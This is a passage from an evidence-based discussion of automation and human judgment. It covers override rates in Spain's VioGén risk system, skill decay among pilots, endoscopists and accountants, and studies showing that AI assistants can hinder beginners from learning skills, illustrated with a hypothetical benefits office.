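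But the effect depends on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the scale, but only a tenth of the next 400 did. When people learned after each answer whether they were right, they became more reluctant to call an ambiguous dot blue as blue dots grew rarer, as in the search experiments. Without feedback, the same people became more willing to call such dots blue. Their d′ stayed largely the same in both conditions. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found much the same in a search task with about a hundred people in each condition. When targets were rare, people with feedback missed a larger share of them, while people without feedback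 raised more false alarms and didn't reliably miss more.

Lyu and colleagues were following up a 2018 experiment by Levari and others in which people judged whether proposals for scientific studies were unethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people began to condemn ambiguous ones. If officers behave the same way, they might make more exceptions as the system improves, because milder excuses would start to look exceptional.

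Whether officers in a real office would drift towards confirming proposals or overriding them probably depends on who complains. A supervisor may question an officer who keeps a payment going, but nobody questions her for confirming a proposal unless the claimant appeals. She therefore hears about her false alarms more often than her misses. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who notice too many false alarms become more cautious, so this imbalance would probably push her towards confirming. This is a guess, because their participants learned about both kinds of error and had no machine recommending an answer.

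Agencies could change the feedback, for example by mixing test cases with known answers into ordinary work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, though false alarms also rose.

### What override rates can show

Governments rarely publish anything as detailed as hit rates and false-alarm rates, but they sometimes report how often staff override the machine. People who worry about automation often cite a low override rate as proof that staff have stopped thinking.

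The best-known figure comes from Spain, where police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer interviews the woman, looks at other evidence and answers 35 questions. VioGén then gives one of five scores, from negligible to extreme, which helps to determine how much protection she gets. According to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), police are trained to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it, but officials say officers accept it about 95 per cent of the time.

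AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the figure to a 2014 study. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, also cites it and concludes that the police are in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm. Spain has since adopted a new protocol under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025 de la SES* (2025), so the figure is weak evidence of how police use the system now.

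Even if it were current, a 5 per cent override rate could come from officers with very different levels of skill. If the score is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, an officer with perfect judgment will override it 5 per cent of the time. If it is wrong in 2 per cent, an officer with a d′ of 2.12 who catches about 63 per cent of the wrong scores and changes about 4 per cent of the right ones will also override it about 5 per cent of the time. An officer with no skill who changes one score in twenty at random will have the same override rate.

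Some evidence suggests that Spanish police should have raised more scores than they did. The New York Times reports that 83 per cent of active cases had scores indicating little risk, and that about 8 per cent of women with a negligible score and 14 per cent with a low one reported being harmed again. That is between 7 and 12 per cent of all cases. Even if the police had used every override to raise one of these women's scores, some of the women would still have had too low a score. But this judges the police with hindsight, since a score can be too low even when nothing in the evidence would have led a skilled officer to raise it.

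The evidence from killings calls for similar caution. The newspaper examined judicial reports and found that 55 of the 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them had negligible or low scores. The interior ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner.

Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022, after her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén gave her a low risk score, the police accepted it, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. Neighbours who had heard her screams told a newspaper that the police never interviewed them. A police report noted that Hemid was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. The officers may have trusted the score too much, or they may have lacked the skill to see that they needed to ask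 more questions. They may also have lacked time, since a police union says one officer is responsible for more than a hundred victims in some places.

VioGén also depends on an officer's judgment before it produces a score. An experienced officer who wins a frightened woman's trust will get fuller answers, and the score will reflect them. The officer may then have no reason to change it. Her override rate would be low because she had already used her skill in getting those answers.

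An override doesn't prove good judgment either. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case that led to a court ruling against the interior ministry in September 2020. A woman had reported her husband and asked for protection, and the algorithm rated the risk as low. Without making further inquiries, the officers lowered the rating to "not appreciated", meaning they saw no appreciable risk. In the statistics, this would count as one of the 5 per cent of cases in which the police didn't follow the algorithm.

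The same problem arose in Polish job centres in the 2010s. Software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which affected the help they could get. Staff could change a profile but seldom did. They may have stopped judging cases themselves, agreed with the software, or disagreed but thought it unwise to say so.

Agencies could get better evidence by recording what officers think before they see the score. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, told The New York Times that it would be better for people "to say what their decision is before seeing what the AI thinks". The agency could then compare each officer's first answer with her final one. If she often recognised a serious risk and then changed her answer to match a low score, she would be deferring. If her first answers also got worse over the years, the agency would have reason to suspect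 lost skill.

### Overriding the right cases

Whether staff override the machine more when it is wrong is a better question than how often they override it. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) could study this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* because of a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls from people who suspect a child is being abused or neglected, and decide whether the county should investigate. Software gives them a risk score for each call. For a time it displayed some scores it had calculated wrongly, and the researchers could compare these with the scores it should have shown.

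The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Their work resembles that of the Spanish police in many ways, but they hadn't simply stopped judging. They had their own information from speaking to the caller, so a score that didn't fit the caller's story could strike them as odd.

The result is encouraging, but a miscalculated score isn't quite the same as an exceptional case. In Allegheny County the software malfunctioned and produced scores that were wrong by its own standards. When the benefits system proposes to stop a hospital patient's payment, it is working as its designers intended, and the officer has to recognise that the rule itself gives the wrong result. Staff could be good at spotting the first kind of error and still miss the second. Many of the call screeners had also learned the job before the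 county introduced the score, so their performance is weak evidence of how people would do after a whole career with the software.

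## How unused skills fade: pilots, endoscopists and accountants

One way to tell lost skill from deference to a machine is to take the machine away. Researchers have studied how pilots, endoscopists and accountants perform without their machines. These jobs are technical, so the results bear on moral skill only by analogy, but they give some idea of how a skill weakens in people who once had it and how hard that weakening is to prove.

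### What people forget first

Skill decay is the decline of a skill through disuse, and it affects some skills much more than others. In 1971 the psychologists Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient at flying on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots' ability to scan the instruments and move the controls had held up surprisingly well. But they had become significantly worse at the thinking that goes with flying, such as remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft was, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something was abnormal.

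Overlearning, or practising a skill well past the point of first getting it right, seems to protect hand-eye skills more than cognitive ones. Casner and colleagues interpret the 1971 results as showing that pilots who have thoroughly learned to handle the controls need only occasional practice to keep that skill, but need more frequent practice to keep cognitive skills, however well they learned them. American rules reflect this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still legally fly by sight without passengers, but a pilot who hasn't practised instrument flying for six months can't legally fly on instruments.

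A skill such as flying also differs from the general abilities behind it, such as working memory and selective attention. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues argue that people keep a skill only by doing the mental work it involves, so they expect it to decay when a machine does all of that work. They think the general abilities are sturdier, because attempts to improve them through training have mostly failed. This assumes that abilities that are hard to improve are also hard to weaken, and Cash and colleagues leave open what decades of reliance on AI might do. If they are right, an officer who stopped judging late forms would get worse at judging them without becoming less attentive in general.

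### Pilots without the computer

Airline pilots don't stop flying for four months. The 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, but computers had done much of the work. An autopilot moves the controls, a flight management computer follows the route from one point to the next, and a "flight director" shows a pilot who is flying by hand which movements to make. Pilots can still practise by switching some of these systems off or by checking the computer's work in flight. Casner and colleagues expected pilots who checked the computer's work to keep their cognitive skills, and those who set the computer and stopped monitoring it to lose them.

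Each pilot did about five hours of simulator tests. A second pilot, who was in on the experiment, carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice. All 16 had learned early in their training to fly without an autopilot or flight director, but only two still practised it at all. Even so, they mostly flew well. While approaching the airport area without either aid, they left the assigned course on 1 of 48 occasions and strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 7 of 48, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. The main exception was when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, where they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

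The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon instead of using the flight management computer. All had learned to do this, but none ever practised it. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the equipment and reach the first beacon. Their difficulties began afterwards, when they had to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to abandon the landing, and six failed to fly the published heading after that point. Only one pilot made none of these mistakes.

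Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and then introduced three faults. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but fewer investigated. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 commented on it, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the 16 set it off four or more times. A benefits officer who thinks a file looks strange but doesn't open the correspondence would fail in much the same way.

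About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were elsewhere 20 per cent of the time with the flight management computer and 5 per cent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation mistakes (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had got out of the habit of following what the computer was doing, and that their skills had faded as a result.

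The evidence for that explanation is thin. With 16 pilots, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The cause could also run the other way, since a pilot who was never good at navigation may have less to think about while a computer does it. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, with no record of how well the pilots had navigated 20 years earlier and no comparison group that had kept using radio beacons. Keeping track of position may always have been harder than holding a speed. The 1971 experiment, which tested people before and after, makes decay plausible, but it can't show how much of these pilots' trouble came from automation.

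### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, they raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

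Four Polish centres installed the AI system in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues later used the records to compare examinations from the three months before the system arrived with examinations done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

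Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but nobody randomly chose which doctors would be exposed to AI, so something else that changed that winter might have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, made this point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, likewise mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients.

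The patients changed during the study. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and the median age of those examined without AI fell from 62 to 59. Age matters because the doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 per cent of younger ones. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower than before. But they adjusted only for whether a patient was under 60, and they didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for an examination. The doctors may also have found fewer adenomas because they were busier.

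Even on days when the system was on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the autumn. That difference could be chance, but a system that raises detection in trials should have pushed the rate up. It may have done little for such experienced doctors, or they may have become less careful even when it was on. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case at least part of the drop on days without AI had nothing to do with the doctors.

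The five women among the 19 doctors also account for much of the drop. Their rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the men's fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall drop would have been about 2 percentage points instead of 6. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, but their rate was unusually high to begin with, and unusually high figures tend to move back towards the average when measured again. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this regression to the mean may explain why the two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls.

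### Less skill or less effort

Even if AI caused the whole drop, we can't tell from a detection rate what the doctors had lost. If 40 per cent of patients had an adenoma in both periods, the doctors found it in 71 per cent of those patients before and 56 per cent after. If only 32 per cent of the later patients had one, the doctors were about as good at finding adenomas as before. If they did find a smaller share, they might have become worse at recognising a growth against the bowel wall, or they might have recognised growths as well as ever but looked less thoroughly. Adenomas count only once a laboratory confirms them, so the rate leaves out false alarms, and nobody can calculate the doctors' sensitivity or criterion from it. Data on how long the doctors spent looking would have helped, but Budzyń and colleagues had none.

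Their own explanation is mostly about effort. They assume that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI during a colonoscopy, and another in which physicians reading mammograms did worse when they expected computer support.

The timing fits a change of habit better than skill decay. These doctors were still practising unaided, as they did 648 of the 1,382 later examinations without AI. The pilots in the 1971 experiment kept their hand-eye skills after four months without flying. It would be odd if doctors with decades of experience lost the ability to see adenomas sooner than that, while still regularly looking for them without AI. Budzyń and colleagues write that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over a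 few months. They say this to argue that time alone didn't cause the drop, but it also counts against decay from using AI. Cash and colleagues cite the study as a possible case of skill decay, but a change of habit would explain it at least as well.

The doctors found the most serious growths about as often as before. Advanced adenomas averaged 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are small, but if the doctors really were missing more growths, they seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous ones.

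### Criticism and later studies

In a letter to the journal under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Reallocation could explain the Polish result only if the doctors kept their new habits when working without AI, and the study contains no information about how they divided their attention.

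In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that the study had understated the problem because it left out sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer but look quite different from ordinary adenomas. They also suggested that doctors with AI wait for its markings instead of searching systematically. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that serrated lesions take more mental effort to detect, so any loss of skill might be greater there.

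The authors' confidence in the finding seems to have varied. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". In their reply to the letters, they called the study hypothesis-generating and said researchers still needed to establish whether the effect was genuine. If the effect is genuine, the randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in their comparison groups may have been doing worse than doctors who never use it. In the Polish data, AI seems to help by about 3 percentage points compared with days without AI in the same winter, but not at all compared with the previous autumn.

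Two larger studies found no loss. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the rooms had AI, and the analysis covered 2,356 patients examined with it and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In examinations without AI, doctors who already had high detection rates kept them up or improved, and those with low rates showed no significant change. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring, but pointed out that the research team included developers of the AI system. (The editorial also contrasts it with a Polish drop "especially among less experienced endoscopists", which is a mistake, since all 19 Polish doctors were very experienced.)

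Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in the group with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers were large, about 2 centimetres across on average, so AI was unlikely to have affected whether doctors saw them. They thought an unmeasured difference between the two groups of patients was a more likely explanation. That is reasonable, but such a difference would also make the study's main result less certain.

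*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether a loss lasts. (Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.) Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 with it and 27.2 afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the last was about the same as the first.

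| Study | Examinations without AI | What the researchers compared | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 1,443 | Before AI, and days without AI soon after it arrived | Adenomas found in 28.4%, then 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | 2,356 | Trend over three years in rooms without AI | Detection kept up or improved |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway, experienced doctors | 2,120 | Before AI, and after its removal | Polyps found in 28.3%, then 27.2% |
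| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway, less experienced doctors | 1,154 | Before AI, and after its removal | Polyps found in 31.9%, then 36.3% |

The Norwegian result is compatible with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI from day to day, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may disappear once the AI is gone, which would be another reason to think the Polish doctors had changed their habits without losing their skill. In the Norwegian study, the average examination in the last phase also took place about four months after the average examination with AI, so a dip in the first few weeks could easily not show up in the overall result.

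The experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the system much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate loss, as the confidence interval for these doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

### Accountants after a decade of automation

Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher at the Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki, studied accountants who had continuously used ordinary automated accounting software, without AI, for more than ten years. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), Rinta-Kahila's team found that when the accountants no longer had the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

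The accountants' case is closer than the Polish study to what people usually mean by losing a skill. A doctor who has got into the habit of looking less carefully can decide to look harder, but an accountant who has forgotten how to do a calculation can't recover it by concentrating. The accountants also had a decade to forget, while the Polish doctors had only about three months.

Reliance on the software could reinforce itself in an office like this. At first an accountant checks the software's figures and could work them out herself. Because the figures are nearly always right, she becomes complacent and checks fewer of them, much as people did in Parasuraman's flight simulations. But checking was the only practice she still had, so she begins to forget how the calculation works. Checking then takes her longer and she catches fewer errors, which gives her another reason to rely on the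 software, until she has no alternative. The software still produces correct figures, so her work may not suffer at any point, and neither she nor her manager has any reason to step in.

The pilots whose minds wandered more and who made more mistakes would fit this pattern. But demonstrating the whole cycle would take years of observation, and researchers who arrive when the software is removed see only the result. They might also mistake a newcomer who never did the calculation by hand for someone whose skill has decayed. Forgetting a routine procedure may not be a disaster if a colleague or a manual can supply the missing steps. It would be more serious if the accountants could no longer tell whether a figure was plausible.

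Rinta-Kahila advises people who use generative AI to be aware of how much they hand over to it and to question what it produces. That advice may be hard to follow for long. The accountant in this example stopped checking because she almost never found anything, and knowing about the risk wouldn't help her find more.

### Noticing the loss and getting the skill back

In a survey before the test, the pilots said they no longer practised navigating by radio beacon. But people can know they are out of practice without knowing what they would get wrong. A pilot who trusts a false airspeed soon hears a stall warning, but a doctor who overlooks an adenoma may not find out about the mistake unless the patient develops cancer years later. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Jacob Sherson, director of the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus University, as saying that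 deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight".

In a survey of American health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. A doctor can share this worry without knowing whether her own detection rate has changed. To find out, she would need a record of her detection rate before the AI arrived and regular results from examinations without it.

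The pilots and accountants had most trouble with the mental part of the work, such as remembering what comes next and what to check it against. The pilots could still handle the aircraft. If benefits officers are similar, an officer who has spent years confirming proposals might still be able to write a good note explaining why a payment should continue. She would be more likely to forget to compare the dates in a hospital letter with the deadline for the form, and so never write the note.

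Whether a faded skill returns probably depends on what caused the decline. People who have only stopped paying attention seem to recover quickly, at least in part, as they did in Parasuraman's flight simulations. The Norwegian doctors' results after they stopped using AI also suggest that any lapse was short. There is much less evidence about people who have forgotten how to do something. Cash and colleagues list as open questions whether refresher training could maintain skills in workplaces that routinely use AI, and how often people would need it.

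The pilots' experience suggests that how much training helps depends on what it covers. Seven of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they handled the three faults no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues think this may be because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. A pilot who has practised those every year may recognise them immediately but still have little practice at diagnosing a new one.

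## How beginners fail to acquire a skill the machine exercises

The pilots who got lost without their computer had once learned to navigate by radio beacon, so an instructor could have refreshed that skill. A benefits officer who joins after the claims system arrives has no earlier skill to refresh. She also never saw officers read the correspondence before deciding, so she has no example of good judgment to compare her own work with. If she confirms a proposal without opening the hospital letter, she will not notice that she has skipped anything.

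Failure to acquire a skill is hard to see in one person, because there is no earlier performance to compare with. But researchers can study it experimentally more easily than they can study skill decay. They can teach beginners something new, give a random half an AI assistant and then test everyone without it, whereas they cannot randomly assign veterans to ten years of automation.

### Learning with an assistant

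Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment at the AI company Anthropic with 52 software developers. All of them knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution if asked, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

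The developers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the others averaged 67 per cent. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). The assistant saved about two minutes on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time. A manager who saw only the finished code would have thought the group with the assistant was doing better.

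The largest gap was on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. These questions were the closest on the quiz to an officer's job of catching the system's mistakes. The median developer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median developer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by getting stuck and then solving the problem. A misspelt name takes seconds to correct and teaches little, but to fix other errors, developers had to understand how Trio works.

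How developers used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the developers by what they asked it for. Half had relied on it to write or debug their code, and they averaged about 33 per cent on the quiz. The other half had asked for explanations or put conceptual questions to it, and they averaged about 70 per cent, slightly more than the group without AI. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted to understand the code may have been people who would have done well anyway.

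Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes the participants as mostly junior, but 48 of the 52 had been coding for at least four years. They were beginners at Trio, but they had much more experience to build on than a trainee officer in her first job.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial, which tested whether a better-designed assistant could prevent the loss. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, in about fifty classes, attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without help on problems very like the ones they had practised.

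Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others used GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. A third group used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes students commonly make. In the table, the score for each program is the average score of the students who had neither, plus the program's estimated effect.

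| How students practised | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent in relative terms, or 5.4 percentage points. That fall is about a fifth of a standard deviation, a much smaller effect than Shen and Tamkin found. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, and its safeguards prevented the harm to exam scores, but its users did no better on the exam than students with books.

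GPT Base gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it for one, so it could have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods. But its logical errors on a practice problem made little difference to how students did on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had mainly used it as a crutch, and the message they sent most often was "What is the answer?" Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned any less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have otherwise.

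Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials by Liu and others, with 1,222 participants, in which people who had used AI did worse once they had to work without it (d of about −0.42). The loss was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), only 48 per cent of the students who had used AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 85 per cent of those who hadn't. But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students with access to AI learned about a quarter more in a session than students without it, and were still somewhat ahead a week later. Some of the initial lead may be due to cheating, because the students with AI access were more likely to break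 the rules on the first test.

AI assistance doesn't always stop beginners learning, but it seems to when it gives them the answer before they have tried to work it out. A claims system proposes a decision on every file, and the trainee can accept it with one click. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) offers weak evidence that this convenience matters. People who could easily get AI help while solving logic puzzles asked for more of it, and their skill improved less than that of people who had no help. The difference in improvement was small enough that it might be due to chance.

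### Trainees whose help nobody needs

Beginners also learn because experienced colleagues need their help. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, spent two years observing surgery at five American hospitals and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more. He explains in *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (Beane, 2018) that in open surgery, the senior surgeon can't do most of the work without a trainee's hands in the patient as well. With a surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console about 15 feet from the patient, controls all four of the robot's arms and can do the whole operation alone.

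The surgeon knows that a resident (a doctor in specialist training) needs practice, but also that the resident would be slower and make more mistakes. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) reports that a resident is lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour robotic procedure. Beane told his university, UC Santa Barbara, that residents "get ten to twenty times less practice". One senior surgeon told him that graduates of top programmes had only watched the robot in use, and that watching was not enough to learn to operate it.

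The trainees in these hospitals lost practice because their seniors could manage without them. The robot made no decisions, so it wasn't exercising judgment in their place. A benefits office could lose its training in the same way. A senior officer with four hundred claims has a reason to pass some to a trainee and answer her questions. Once software settles most of the claims, the senior officer may find it quicker to do the rest herself.

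A minority of the surgical trainees did become competent. Some specialised in robotics early, at the expense of their general training, and others spent hours on simulators and watching recorded operations on YouTube. Many operated at the edge of their ability with little supervision. Some urology trainees sought out departments where the senior surgeons were less expert with the robot and so more likely to let a trainee use it. Surgeons then gave more console time to trainees who already operated well, which left less for the others. Trainees who struggled still qualified and could legally perform robotic surgery.

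Beane's evidence comes from observation and interviews, so it explains how trainees lost practice better than it measures how badly they operated afterwards. Hospitals have also changed their teaching since. The University of California, San Francisco says that a programme it created in 2018 now trains people in robotic surgery from medical school onwards (UCSF, 2025). CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, runs a yearly simulation course for its senior trainees, one of whom said that time at the console could still be hard to get during routine care.

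Beane also recounts a study of an investment bank by Callen Anthony of New York University. Junior analysts there collected data, while senior partners interpreted the valuations that software produced from it. One group ignored this division and did the analysis together. They were slower and made mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned how a valuation works. They also discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. The bank might never have found this out if the juniors had only collected data.

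Beginners can stop consulting senior colleagues about some of their work without anyone planning it. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports that 12 of the 13 junior software developers interviewed no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and the overall design. That may be a better use of a senior developer's time. But if a trainee officer takes only her difficult files to a colleague, the colleague won't ask whether she looked at the correspondence in an easy one.

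### Learning the wrong thing

Writers on medical training call failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling". They also describe "mis-skilling", in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that looks like a real one. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Teng and others in which medical students read misleading explanations from an AI. The students diagnosed less accurately than they did with no explanation, and their confidence no longer corresponded to whether they were right.

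If the system never flags letters from the fire service, a trainee officer might reasonably conclude after a year that a house fire isn't good cause, even though nothing she was told was false. She would be harder to help than a trainee who realised she didn't know, because she would have no reason to ask.

Beginners are poor judges of their own ability even without AI. Tsim and colleagues describe a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95 per cent overestimated how well they had done. A supervisor may not notice the problem either. In one case they cite, a second-year resident had an AI-generated note with a flawless structure but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. Tsim and colleagues propose sorting tasks by what the learner can already do and having human experts teach the ones that need ethical judgment. They present this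 as a framework for others to test and offer no data on whether it works.

### A trainee's caseload

How much practice trainees lose to automation depends on which cases the system sends to people. A trainee officer might handle 1,000 files a year, 20 of them exceptional, until her agency buys a system that settles 900 itself and refers the other 100 to her. If the system recognises only a quarter of the exceptional cases, it will refer five of them and settle the other 15 as if they were ordinary.

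| | Files she reads in a year | Exceptional files she meets | Exceptional files that arrive unmarked | Years to meet 100 exceptional files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| System refers a quarter of exceptional files | 100 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| System refers every exceptional file | 100 | 20 | 0 | 5 |

With the system, she needs twenty years to meet as many exceptional cases as she would otherwise have met in five, and all of them arrive marked as difficult. She still has to work out which of the 100 files are exceptional and which are merely complicated. But she opens each one knowing that something may be wrong with it, so she never practises spotting an exceptional case in a file that looks routine.

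The five cases are also a biased sample, because they are the kinds of exception the system can already detect. If the agency later asks her to check the 900 files the system settled, she will be looking for 15 exceptional cases of kinds she may never have seen.

Now suppose the system refers every exceptional case. The trainee meets 20 a year among only 80 ordinary files, and if the agency lets her, she can spend ten times as long on each. She would get concentrated practice in weighing excuses, possibly better training than the old job gave her, but she still wouldn't practise noticing which cases are exceptional. That matters less while the system catches them all, but someone has to find out when it stops doing so, for example because claimants develop a new kind of problem.

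An agency is unlikely to pay an officer to read two files a week, though. It might give her the referrals from 10,000 claims instead. Even if the system recognised only a quarter of the exceptional cases, she would then see 50 a year among her 1,000 files. That is more than she saw before the system arrived. The agency would need only a tenth as many trainees, and none of them would learn to notice an unmarked exception.

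The number of cases handled is also a useful measure of learning only if trainees learn something from each one. A trainee who wrongly stops 20 payments and never finds out may learn less than one who discusses five difficult files with a good supervisor.

### From an hour's coding to a career

Shen and Tamkin tested people minutes after they had first used Trio, and they point out that skills ideally form over months or years. A developer who needed the library at work would use it again and might soon catch up. Longer studies lack random assignment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of learners practise differently from earlier ones, a change consistent with help from AI, but its tests couldn't establish that AI was the cause.

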